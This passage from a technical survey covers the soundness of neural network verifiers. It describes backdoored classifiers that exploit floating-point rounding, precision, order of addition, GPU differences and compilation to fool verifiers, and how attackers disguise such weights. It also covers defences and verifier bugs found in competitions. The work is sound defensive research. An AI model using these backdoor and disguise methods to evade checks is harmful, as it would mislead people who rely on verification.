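Standard attack programs did better than the complete verifier. Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error, succeeded on over 30% of images, and an attack that starts from random points succeeded on over 90%. But when Zombori and colleagues changed the trigger to a 3 by 3 pattern of light and dark pixels in a corner of the image, both attacks did no better than on the clean network, where they succeeded on less than 3% of images. Such a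 specific pattern is hard to find by searching, which is a reason to want a proof.

Zombori and colleagues also ran preliminary tests of other verifiers. Neurify reported all 1,000 backdoored examples as safe, but it also produced infinite and undefined numbers, so an ordinary bug may have been responsible. Nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 examples as safe, and RefinePoly 33 of 980; both left the rest undecided. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, gave the right answer on the simple network but could not process the larger one.

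Szász and colleagues later ran the same attack on the first 100 MNIST test images. It still fooled MIPVerify, RefinePoly and a newer verifier called MN-BaB, but not DeepPoly, DeepZ or the double-precision versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. They explain that bound propagation in the usual order of addition covers the backdoor's output, so the attack works only on verifiers that rely on optimisation in some form. They also designed other networks whose backdoors respond to the machine they run on, and some of these fooled every verifier they tested.

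### Hiding the large weights

Anyone who looked through the weights would notice a value of 10¹⁷, so Zombori and colleagues replaced each large weight with a chain of smaller ones. For ω = 2⁵⁴, a chain of 20 layers needs weights of about 6.5, and one of 50 layers needs weights of about 2.1. They drew the weights at random around these values and set the last one so that the product was exactly ω. They also replaced a neuron whose constant input looked suspicious.

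The disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers at every value of ω above 2⁵⁴. At 2⁵⁴, 92% to 99% of them fooled it with all three, depending on the settings.

Zombori and colleagues tested the disguise on the small network, not on the MNIST classifier. A chain of 20 or 50 extra layers would look strange in a classifier with only a few. To hide the chain, they suggest adding dummy neurons and copying the host network's weight distribution, but they don't claim this would make it undetectable. They expect an arms race between people who hide such constructions and people who look for them.

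### Perturbing the weights

The attack depends on two huge weights that cancel exactly, so Zombori and colleagues propose multiplying every weight by a random factor between 1 − 10⁻⁹ and 1 + 10⁻⁹ before verification. With ω = 2⁵⁴, the two large terms then typically differ by millions, so it no longer matters if the solver loses the 1 to rounding.

If the difference is negative, C is always 0, so the backdoor never activates. If it is positive, the backdoor still works but the verifier can now detect it. The two outcomes are about equally likely. Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify on perturbed copies of the MNIST network in which the backdoor still worked, and it revealed the backdoor for 98.3% of test images. With larger perturbations, it did so for fewer images, 91.03% at 10⁻⁶ and 75.85% at 10⁻³. An honest supplier loses very little, because perturbing the clean network by 10⁻⁹ changed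 neither its accuracy nor its verification result.

A clean result from this defence may only mean that the perturbation disabled the backdoor, which is still there if the buyer then runs the original network. The buyer can repeat the test with new random perturbations, and a backdoor of this kind would pass ten independent tests less than one time in a thousand. A simpler solution is to approve and use the perturbed copy instead of the original.

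Larger perturbations might also reveal a backdoor. When Zombori and colleagues perturbed the weights by up to 1%, the clean network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the backdoored network's fell to 37.44%. They didn't propose this as a detection method, and an attacker who knew about it might design a less fragile backdoor.

Zombori and colleagues offer the defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible. Verifying in higher precision than the network uses would not prevent such attacks, because an attacker could design a network that relies on a rounding error which occurs in the network but not in the verifier.

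### Why a safety margin is not enough

One partial defense is to prove slightly more than is claimed, for example by verifying a network for ε = 0.1 but claiming robustness only for 0.09999. This would probably stop many attacks that depend on an ordinary network's rounding errors, as CROWN's loose bounds did. But Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin. An attacker who supplies the network can also scale its scores to make the error larger.

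Jin and colleagues also argue that reducing a certified radius by a fixed amount is not always enough, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and depends on the data. They describe a linear classifier with very large inputs and very small weights for which the error in the computed radius reaches about 1,000. They also say it is easy to construct classifiers that have adversarial examples within the radius even after 0.1 is subtracted from it.

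A sound margin for rounding error has to come from the calculation itself, for instance by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports that accounting for rounding this way doubles the memory a verifier needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

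## Networks that pass in one form and misbehave in another

If a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, its range is certain to contain the exact output of the mathematical network. But the deployed network also rounds, possibly in a different order or to a different number of digits, so its output may lie outside that range. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every result the deployed network can produce. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound, although the developers of some claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic.

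### How a correct range can miss the computed result

Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares three ways of adding 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision, which skips the odd whole numbers just above 2^53:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Verifier's range |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
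| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

The exact sum is 2^53 + 2. Nothing in the last row needs rounding, so the verifier's range contains only that number. But a machine that starts with 2^53 rounds away each 1 it adds and gets 2^53, which is outside the range. A verifier using exact arithmetic would also miss this result.

Szász and colleagues proved that the range contains the computed result if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network and uses the same precision. However, many deployed networks don't add in a fixed order, because a graphics processor may add the parts of a long sum in a different order from one run to the next. The verifier would then need to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results.

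No simple rule finds the worst order in which to add numbers. Adding the largest first does not always give the lowest result, even though small numbers can get lost that way. If the numbers are 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2^53 + 6, because the computer rounds each 1.25 up to 2. Adding the smallest first gives 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general, as other researchers have shown for a very similar problem.

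### Networks that detect where they run

To exploit these differences, Szász and colleagues designed detector neurons, whose output depends on the machine instead of the input. They added these neurons to the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used for their solver attack, along with a similar switch that moves every answer up by one class. The earlier backdoor needed a changed pixel, but these networks misclassify unaltered images when run in certain environments.

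The precision detector computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. A network built to misbehave in single precision classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single. The 0.11% are images that the original classifier gets wrong and the shift happens to correct. Another version worked in single precision and misbehaved in double.

Of the three order detectors, the hardest for verifiers adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a number ω just large enough that ω + 1 rounds back to ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, and the network behaves normally. A machine that adds ω first loses every 1 and gets 0, which triggers the switch. A verifier's range includes 0 only if the verifier adds ω first or second. The medium detector replaces each 1 with 2/512, and then every order except left to right gives a range that includes 0. With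 the easy detector, even adding from left to right gives a range that covers the misbehaviour.

Szász and colleagues ran these networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, an ordinary or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network with the easy detector was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. With the Flux library on an ordinary processor, it was accurate on single images but not on batches of ten. A buyer who tested the network with one batch size and used it with another could therefore see it behave completely differently. The medium detector triggered in only one of the eight environments, and the hardest in none.

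They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, using the first 100 MNIST test images:

| Verifiers | Precision | Easy order | Medium order | Hardest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

When the verifiers missed a backdoor, they reported 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust, about as many as for the clean classifier. MIPVerify and MN-BaB found the easy backdoor by accident, because it triggered on the machine that ran the verifier.

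The precision result is the most worrying in practice, because developers often run a network at a different precision from the one the verifier used. The hardest order attack is weaker evidence, since nobody has seen that network misbehave. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list the orders a complicated environment might use.

Szász and colleagues also concede that their backdoors are easy to spot, because the weights are huge and the detectors ignore the input. An attacker could make them harder to spot by spreading the weights over several layers, as Zombori and colleagues did, or by making the backdoor require both a changed pixel and a particular precision. Zombori and colleagues' defence of randomly perturbing the weights might work here too, since ω and −ω would no longer cancel exactly, but Szász and colleagues don't report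 trying it.

### False certificates from exact arithmetic

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own because it computes with exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues had written the certifier and formally verified it, meaning they proved mathematically that it does what it should.

It uses a simpler method than the verifiers above. For each competing class it computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change: if the input moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L·d. The distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one. The certifier declares an input x robust if, for every competing class,

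margin(x) > L·ε

This takes milliseconds, because the certifier computes the constants once per network. The constants usually overestimate how sensitive the network is, so the slack might cover any rounding errors in the deployed network.

Murray first looked for any false certificates. He moved test images across a decision boundary, then searched back along the line for certified inputs extremely close to the boundary. He stopped after collecting 30 for each of three image classifiers, all running in single precision. The perturbation balls had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

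He then searched for false certificates on real test images at the radii Tobler and colleagues had used: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. Both the certified image and the image that refuted its certificate had to use ordinary 8-bit pixel values. He found no false certificates on the three ordinarily trained networks. The search was incomplete, so it doesn't prove that none exist, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters for such networks at these radii.

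The result changed when he gave the attacker control of the network. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they don't affect the Lipschitz constants, because a constant added to a neuron doesn't change how fast its output varies. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a neuron's value of 3.14 becomes 1,000,003.125. The output layer adds more rounding errors of this size, and subtracting the million doesn't remove the errors.

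| Network | Constant added | Refuted certificates | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The counts of refuted certificates are minimums, because a better search might refute more.

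Anyone who inspected the altered networks would notice the constants, particularly since the originals had none, but the certifier doesn't check for anything like this. It approved almost the same images as before because, in exact arithmetic, the altered networks are almost the same as the originals.

### A graphics processor as the trigger

The attacks described so far use conspicuously large numbers. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need such numbers to change the answer for a single chosen input. In their example, a company develops a model on cheap graphics processors and runs it in production on more powerful ones. The attacker wants the production machines to misclassify the input and the development machines to classify it correctly, so that anyone who investigates the error on a development machine finds nothing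 wrong.

The difference the attacker can exploit is tiny. Möller and colleagues added up the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01, which should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

An attacker can't simply train the network to give different answers on two processors, because training needs to know how a small change in the weights changes the output, and rounding differences jump about too irregularly for that. Möller and colleagues instead alternate between two steps:

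1. Adjust the weights until the two highest scores for the chosen input are almost tied, while penalising any change to the rest of the network.

2. Make 256 variants of the network, half by reordering weights in ways that are mathematically equivalent and half by flipping five bits in the weights. Run the variants on both processors and keep one that gives different answers.

They tried this on three image classifiers and five Nvidia set-ups, with 100 attempts for each pair of set-ups and up to six rounds per attempt. In single precision, the average success rate for each set-up was at least 94%, except with the classifier ResNet-18 on two A100 set-ups, which gave identical results to each other and so left no difference to exploit. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

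The attack worked more than half the time for up to four unrelated chosen images, but was ineffective for larger sets. A robustness verifier would also be very unlikely to certify a chosen input, because the network's top two scores for it are almost tied. But the attacker can rely on nobody running a verifier on that particular input, and a certificate for a different input would not cover it.

### Models that change when someone compiles or quantizes them

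Developers often pass a finished network through a compiler, which rewrites it to run faster on particular hardware. For example, a compiler may replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2, whose result can round differently (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*).

Ordinary tests would probably not show a problem. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers on two kinds of hardware and compared each compiled version with the original on 100 test images. The scores always differed, by at most about 10⁻⁶, but the predicted classes were the same in all 18 combinations.

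They then designed networks to exploit these small differences. Their attack splits a network in two at an activation layer and makes that layer amplify the difference between the original and compiled versions. When an image contains the attacker's trigger pattern, the second half of the compiled network receives very different numbers from the second half of the original. They tested the attack on six models, using unmodified official compilers. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than random guessing, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, it worked every time. The two versions always agreed on clean inputs, so a developer who compared them on normal data would notice nothing wrong.

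Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and for 31 of them found inputs that the model classified differently after compilation. They searched for inputs on which the model's top two scores were almost tied, so a tiny difference could change the answer. An attacker might sometimes benefit from such a change, but a planted trigger that works on any image is much more useful.

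Quantization makes larger changes. Developers quantize a network by storing its weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually time. If each quantized weight must be a multiple of 0.1, for example, 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2, so many different full-precision networks become the same quantized one. An attacker can start with a quantized network that contains a backdoor and look for a full-precision network that behaves harmlessly but rounds to it. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier papers on models that acquire a backdoor when quantized, but they consider compilation more deceptive because users generally assume that a compiler preserves what a model does.

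The obvious precaution with quantization is to test or verify the network after quantizing it. The same precaution applies to compilation but is harder to take, because compiled models often lack the high-level structure that analysis tools need.

### Fixing the order or avoiding floating point

If the deployed network always adds in a known order, a verifier can add in the same order, and Szász and colleagues' proof then guarantees that the verifier's bounds hold. Fixing the order on one machine can take little extra time. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) turned on the available settings for repeatable results while running Qwen3-8B, a language model, and the model took 0.3% longer to run on average over 100 inputs.

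However, these settings don't make different graphics processors produce identical results. For that, developers would have to give up the hardware makers' optimised libraries and redesign how processors divide up long sums, which Yao and colleagues consider impractical. Otherwise, a user would have to repeat the verification after changing the processor, the library or even the batch size. The verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested don't take the deployment environment into account, so somebody would first have to add that capability.

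Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by storing every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total never exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative but don't test it. Its main drawback is that developers have to quantize the network, and Szász and colleagues note that quantized models often lose considerable accuracy.

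### Adding a bound for rounding error

Murray's solution is to require a larger margin. He adds two terms to the original check:

computed margin(x) > L·ε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. The check needs both because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to the exact network. Subtracting E₁ from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin there. Subtracting L·ε then gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any other input x′ in the ball, and subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the computed margin at x′. If this final bound is positive, the deployed network gives x′ the same class as x.

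To find these limits, Murray works through the network one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

D′ = α·D + β

Here α is the most the layer can magnify an existing error, and β is the most error it can add through its own rounding. Because β grows with the size of the numbers in the layer, the method certified no images at the standard radii on the three networks with huge constants. It also rejected every other false certificate that Murray had found.

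For any order of addition, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most roughly n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The exact factor is (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. In Szász and colleagues' hardest order detector, about 500 terms have absolute values that add up to about 2 × 2²⁴, so the error could be as large as about 1,000. The true sum is 512, so the range of possible results includes the 0 that triggers the backdoor.

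A stricter check certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this drop on six networks running in single precision. HIGGS is a set of particle physics data, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. The last column gives the results when the user also runs each input in double precision before deployment and replaces some of the worst-case limits with measurements.

| Network | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified with Murray's bound | Certified with measurements |
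|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss seems acceptable for most of these networks, but the CIFAR-10 network lost 27 percentage points. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only about one. Murray attributes the difference to the ratio of input size to perturbation size (ε), which is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Larger inputs cause larger rounding errors, and a smaller ε leaves less slack in the original check.

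Certification takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The older approach, which tracks ranges through the network, works less well with single precision. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. Even when he accounted for only part of the rounding error, GPUPoly lost at least 30% of its verified accuracy on four of the five image networks and almost 99% on one of them.

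In half precision, however, Murray's method certified nothing. In this format u is 2⁻¹¹, so n·u is 1.5 for a layer with 3,072 inputs, and the possible error is larger than the numbers being added. This is a serious limitation because developers often use short formats to make models faster. Many processors multiply in half precision but add in single precision, which should reduce the error. Murray leaves this case to future work.

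Murray's guarantee also relies on the machine rounding each operation separately in the standard way. He ran the networks in a simple program that does this, not in the widely used machine learning library TensorFlow, because TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero. His main proof doesn't cover operations that a compiler has merged or the special routines of particular processors, so it might not apply to Chen and colleagues' compiled networks. Murray checked his theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

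### Verifying the code that runs

Another approach is to verify the program that implements the network, including its number formats and order of operations. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) use the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), to show what this can reveal. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls when x rises. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would wrongly conclude that the output can't fall.

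Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time and sometimes gave wrong answers. The networks in Murray's experiments are tiny by current standards, but they all have more than 170,000 parameters.

Verifying C code would also not show how a network behaves on a graphics processor, which normally runs the manufacturer's own routines. Even on an ordinary processor, the results of functions such as the exponential depend on which math library the program uses. For now, this approach seems useful mainly for small networks in embedded devices, where the developer controls both the code and the processor.

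### Checking outputs within a tolerance

Yao and colleagues' system, TAO, checks individual runs instead of proving a property for every input. It is meant for customers who pay a provider to run a publicly available model. The provider might save money by secretly using a smaller or quantized model. The customer can't detect this by rerunning the model and checking for an identical answer, because results differ slightly between machines even when the provider is honest.

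TAO therefore accepts small differences. Before deployment, the model's owner runs sample inputs on several kinds of graphics processor, records how much the results of each operation differ, and multiplies the largest differences by three to get the tolerances. The owner also publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the network's structure, so nobody can change them later without detection.

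The provider then runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the result. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands. A challenger who reruns the model and finds too large a difference can start a dispute. The provider divides the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerances. They repeat this until only one operation is left. If the result of that operation is outside a worst-case bound on rounding error, the dispute is settled. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the result is also within the tighter measured tolerances.

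In the tests, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the calculation in two. The challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as it takes to run the model once.

A dishonest provider could try to change the answer by adding an error to many operations while keeping each one within the tolerance. Yao and colleagues tried this on an image classifier and two language models, using an adaptive attack that took the tolerances into account. With measured tolerances, none of the 1,250 attempts on each model succeeded, even when the tolerances were made three times looser. With worst-case bounds alone, between 14.6% and 58.6% of attacks on the language model BERT-large succeeded, depending on the probability the model originally assigned to the attacker's chosen answer. A tighter statistical version of the bounds stopped all the attacks on BERT-large but still let through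 up to 2.4% on Qwen3-8B. The measured tolerances caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

TAO relies partly on fines. If someone checks 5% of results, the fine has to be more than about 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. Such a fine should deter a provider who only wants to cut costs, but not necessarily one who stands to gain a lot from a single wrong answer. TAO also requires a committee with an honest majority and challengers whose hardware is comparable to the provider's.

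TAO does not protect customers from a dishonest model owner, and Yao and colleagues' attack tests assume that only the provider cheats. Because the two processors differ only in normal rounding, a provider could honestly run one of Möller and colleagues' networks and still get the attacker's chosen answer, and there would be no reason for TAO to reject that answer.

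## Software bugs in verifiers, and the tests and proofs that catch them

A verifier is a large program, and an ordinary programming mistake can cause much larger errors in its proofs than rounding does. In 2023 the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, included a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others. Marabou, a verifier from the group that developed Reluplex, reported that every property in the benchmark held, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's claims turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how it used an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, *SoundnessBench*, 2024).

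### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

Nobody knows the right answers to most of the competition's problems in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports "fails" to supply a counterexample they can run. If no tool supplies one, they count "holds" as correct. A tool therefore earns points for a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample.

A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Reporting "holds" without proof would therefore raise a tool's expected score whenever the chance of being refuted is below 1 in 16. Nobody has accused a team of guessing, but a bug that makes a tool report "holds" too often can raise its score in the same way.

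The vision transformer benchmark was especially unlikely to expose such a bug. Its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, wanted hard problems, so they removed images that a basic version of CROWN could certify. They also removed images for which projected gradient descent found an adversarial example from any of 1,000 starting points. This left few properties that another tool could easily refute. The designers warn in Kaulen and colleagues' report that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

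Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they share code and methods. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which took first and second place in 2025, both used the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds. Several tools use Gurobi, and many search for counterexamples with projected gradient descent. A bug in a shared library can give two tools the same wrong answer, and if one tool's search misses a counterexample, similar searches will probably miss it too.

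### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples known only to the people who planted them. A verifier must have a bug if it reports that a property "holds" when the network contains a planted counterexample to it.

They started with random inputs and gave each one a random label, 0 or 1. For half of the inputs, they also chose a point near a corner of the perturbation ball, where the network should give the wrong answer. Training then pursued two goals that conflict with each other:

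1. The network should misclassify the planted point, but only just. If s_right and s_wrong are the two class scores there, the penalty is max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01), which is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.

2. The network should classify everything else in the ball correctly. At each step of training, an attack searches the ball for errors and the network learns to correct them.

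Correcting one error tended to bring back earlier ones, so the network was trained on the errors from the last 300 rounds together. Zhou and colleagues tested this on four networks, and training on only the latest errors produced no hidden counterexamples. Without the 0.01 limit, the networks averaged at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of 10, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

Finally, they attacked the finished networks much harder than in training, using 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each and a second attack program called AutoAttack. They discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found, which left 206 of the 260 across the benchmark's 26 networks. The benchmark also includes 260 inputs with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property fails.

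The planted counterexamples are hard to find because they lie in tiny pockets. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube extending that far from the counterexample in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the ε-ball, so random sampling has practically no chance of hitting it. Attacks that follow the network's gradient do better, but the network was trained against those attacks.

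Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. The 2023 version of Marabou reported "holds" for 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers and for all 10 false properties of a network that used tanh, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause is unknown.

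α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling. A pooling layer slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. These two networks had 10 hidden counterexamples between them. When the tools split problems on neurons, both wrongly reported that all 10 properties held. When they split on input ranges, α,β-CROWN was wrong on 7 and NeuralSAT on 4.

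α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had inherited the same bug from auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that no two positions overlapped. When positions did overlap, as when a window three pixels wide moves one pixel at a time, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers used Zhou and colleagues' test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed the bug, since they often gave the same false answer.

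PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a tool that never proves anything also passes the test. Neither tool proved any of the ordinary properties of the pooling networks, and this version of Marabou couldn't process vision transformers at all.

The benchmark can also miss fairly large bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input ranges and the ranges the tools computed for neurons. The tools produced their first false proof only when the ranges had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. In another test, the tools randomly skipped cases they should have checked, and the benchmark exposed the bug only when they skipped 38% to 45% of new cases at each step. A likely reason is that a damaged tool must still finish its false proof within the time limit, which is difficult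 on these networks. Rounding errors are far smaller than these bugs, so the benchmark is unlikely to catch them.

### Problems with answers known by construction

The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino proposed for the competition, turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. The correct answers come from the formulas instead of from training. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution, which is the case for half of them.

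Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause. But this works only when each input is exactly 0 or 1, so the second output becomes positive when any input lies in between. One expression that can do this is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

For x between 0 and 1, this equals x up to one half and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

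In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright each got all 100 benchmark problems right. The benchmark is a good test of how a tool searches through cases, but its networks contain no convolution, pooling or attention, so it could not have revealed the bugs that Zhou and colleagues found.

General software verifiers also make mistakes on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems in C code. On average, the verifiers solved about 11% correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Developers lose time investigating a wrong "unsafe" verdict, but a wrong "safe" verdict is more dangerous because it gives them no reason to look further. The error rate fell after Manino and colleagues released their benchmark, so problems with known answers seem to help developers find bugs.

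### Wrong verdicts in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The organisers publish how many incorrect results each tool gave. The table shows these counts for the regular track in both years, with a dash where a tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
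| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Act | – | – | 10 |

These counts include cases where a tool reported "fails" but didn't supply a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. The clearest example is Agate, whose developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. A user could easily notice this kind of error.

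The 2025 report has two sets of figures because some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The two machines rounded differently, a problem the organisers had not seen in earlier competitions. They therefore counted the results again, accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

Under the looser rule, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more "holds" verdicts counted as wrong. SobolBox lost 382 of its 1,122 previously correct "holds" verdicts, about a third, which is not surprising for a tool that relies on sampling. But the looser rule may also be unfair to sound tools. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the problem, so a property can hold as written but fail once the organisers relax its limits.

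The 2026 rules try to separate these cases. The organisers run each counterexample on an ordinary processor with a fixed version of the software. The input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that reported "holds". If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against other tools. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both get full points. This seems reasonable for a competition, but someone deciding whether to deploy a network would still need to know what the network does on their own machine.

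Most of the 2026 errors by established tools came from safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers. It accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so the new rules may explain some of the increase in its errors. SobolBox improved mainly by reporting "holds" less often, and it had only 204 accepted "holds" verdicts in 2026.

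The 2026 competition also included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of them and found valid counterexamples for 45, so many of the planted counterexamples were no longer hidden from the best tool. It got the remaining one wrong, which was its only error in the regular track. NeuralSAT made 8 errors. Zhou and colleagues expected attacks to improve and recommended training new networks against each stronger attack.

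Vibecheck came second overall with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from their instructions. The result suggests that a verifier doesn't have to be written by hand to do well on these tests. But many of the benchmarks had been public for years, so a clean record on them is weaker evidence of how reliable the tool would be on new kinds of networks.

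The vision transformer benchmark produced another suspicious result in 2026. A tool called Act reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so Act received full points. But Act proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and only 1 of the 50 true properties in SAT ReLU. It may have a better method for vision transformers. Running it on Zhou and colleagues' vision transformers, whose planted counterexamples exposed errors in Marabou, would help check its results.

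Act also includes a check that requires no known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the value of each neuron with the range the verifier computed for it. A value outside the range means the range is wrong, even if the final verdict is right. But the check can miss a bug that shows up only on inputs it doesn't sample.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Testing can find bugs in a verifier but can't show that a particular verdict is correct. Another approach is to have the verifier write out a proof for each "holds" verdict, which a separate, much simpler program called a proof checker checks. The user then needs to trust only the proof checker.

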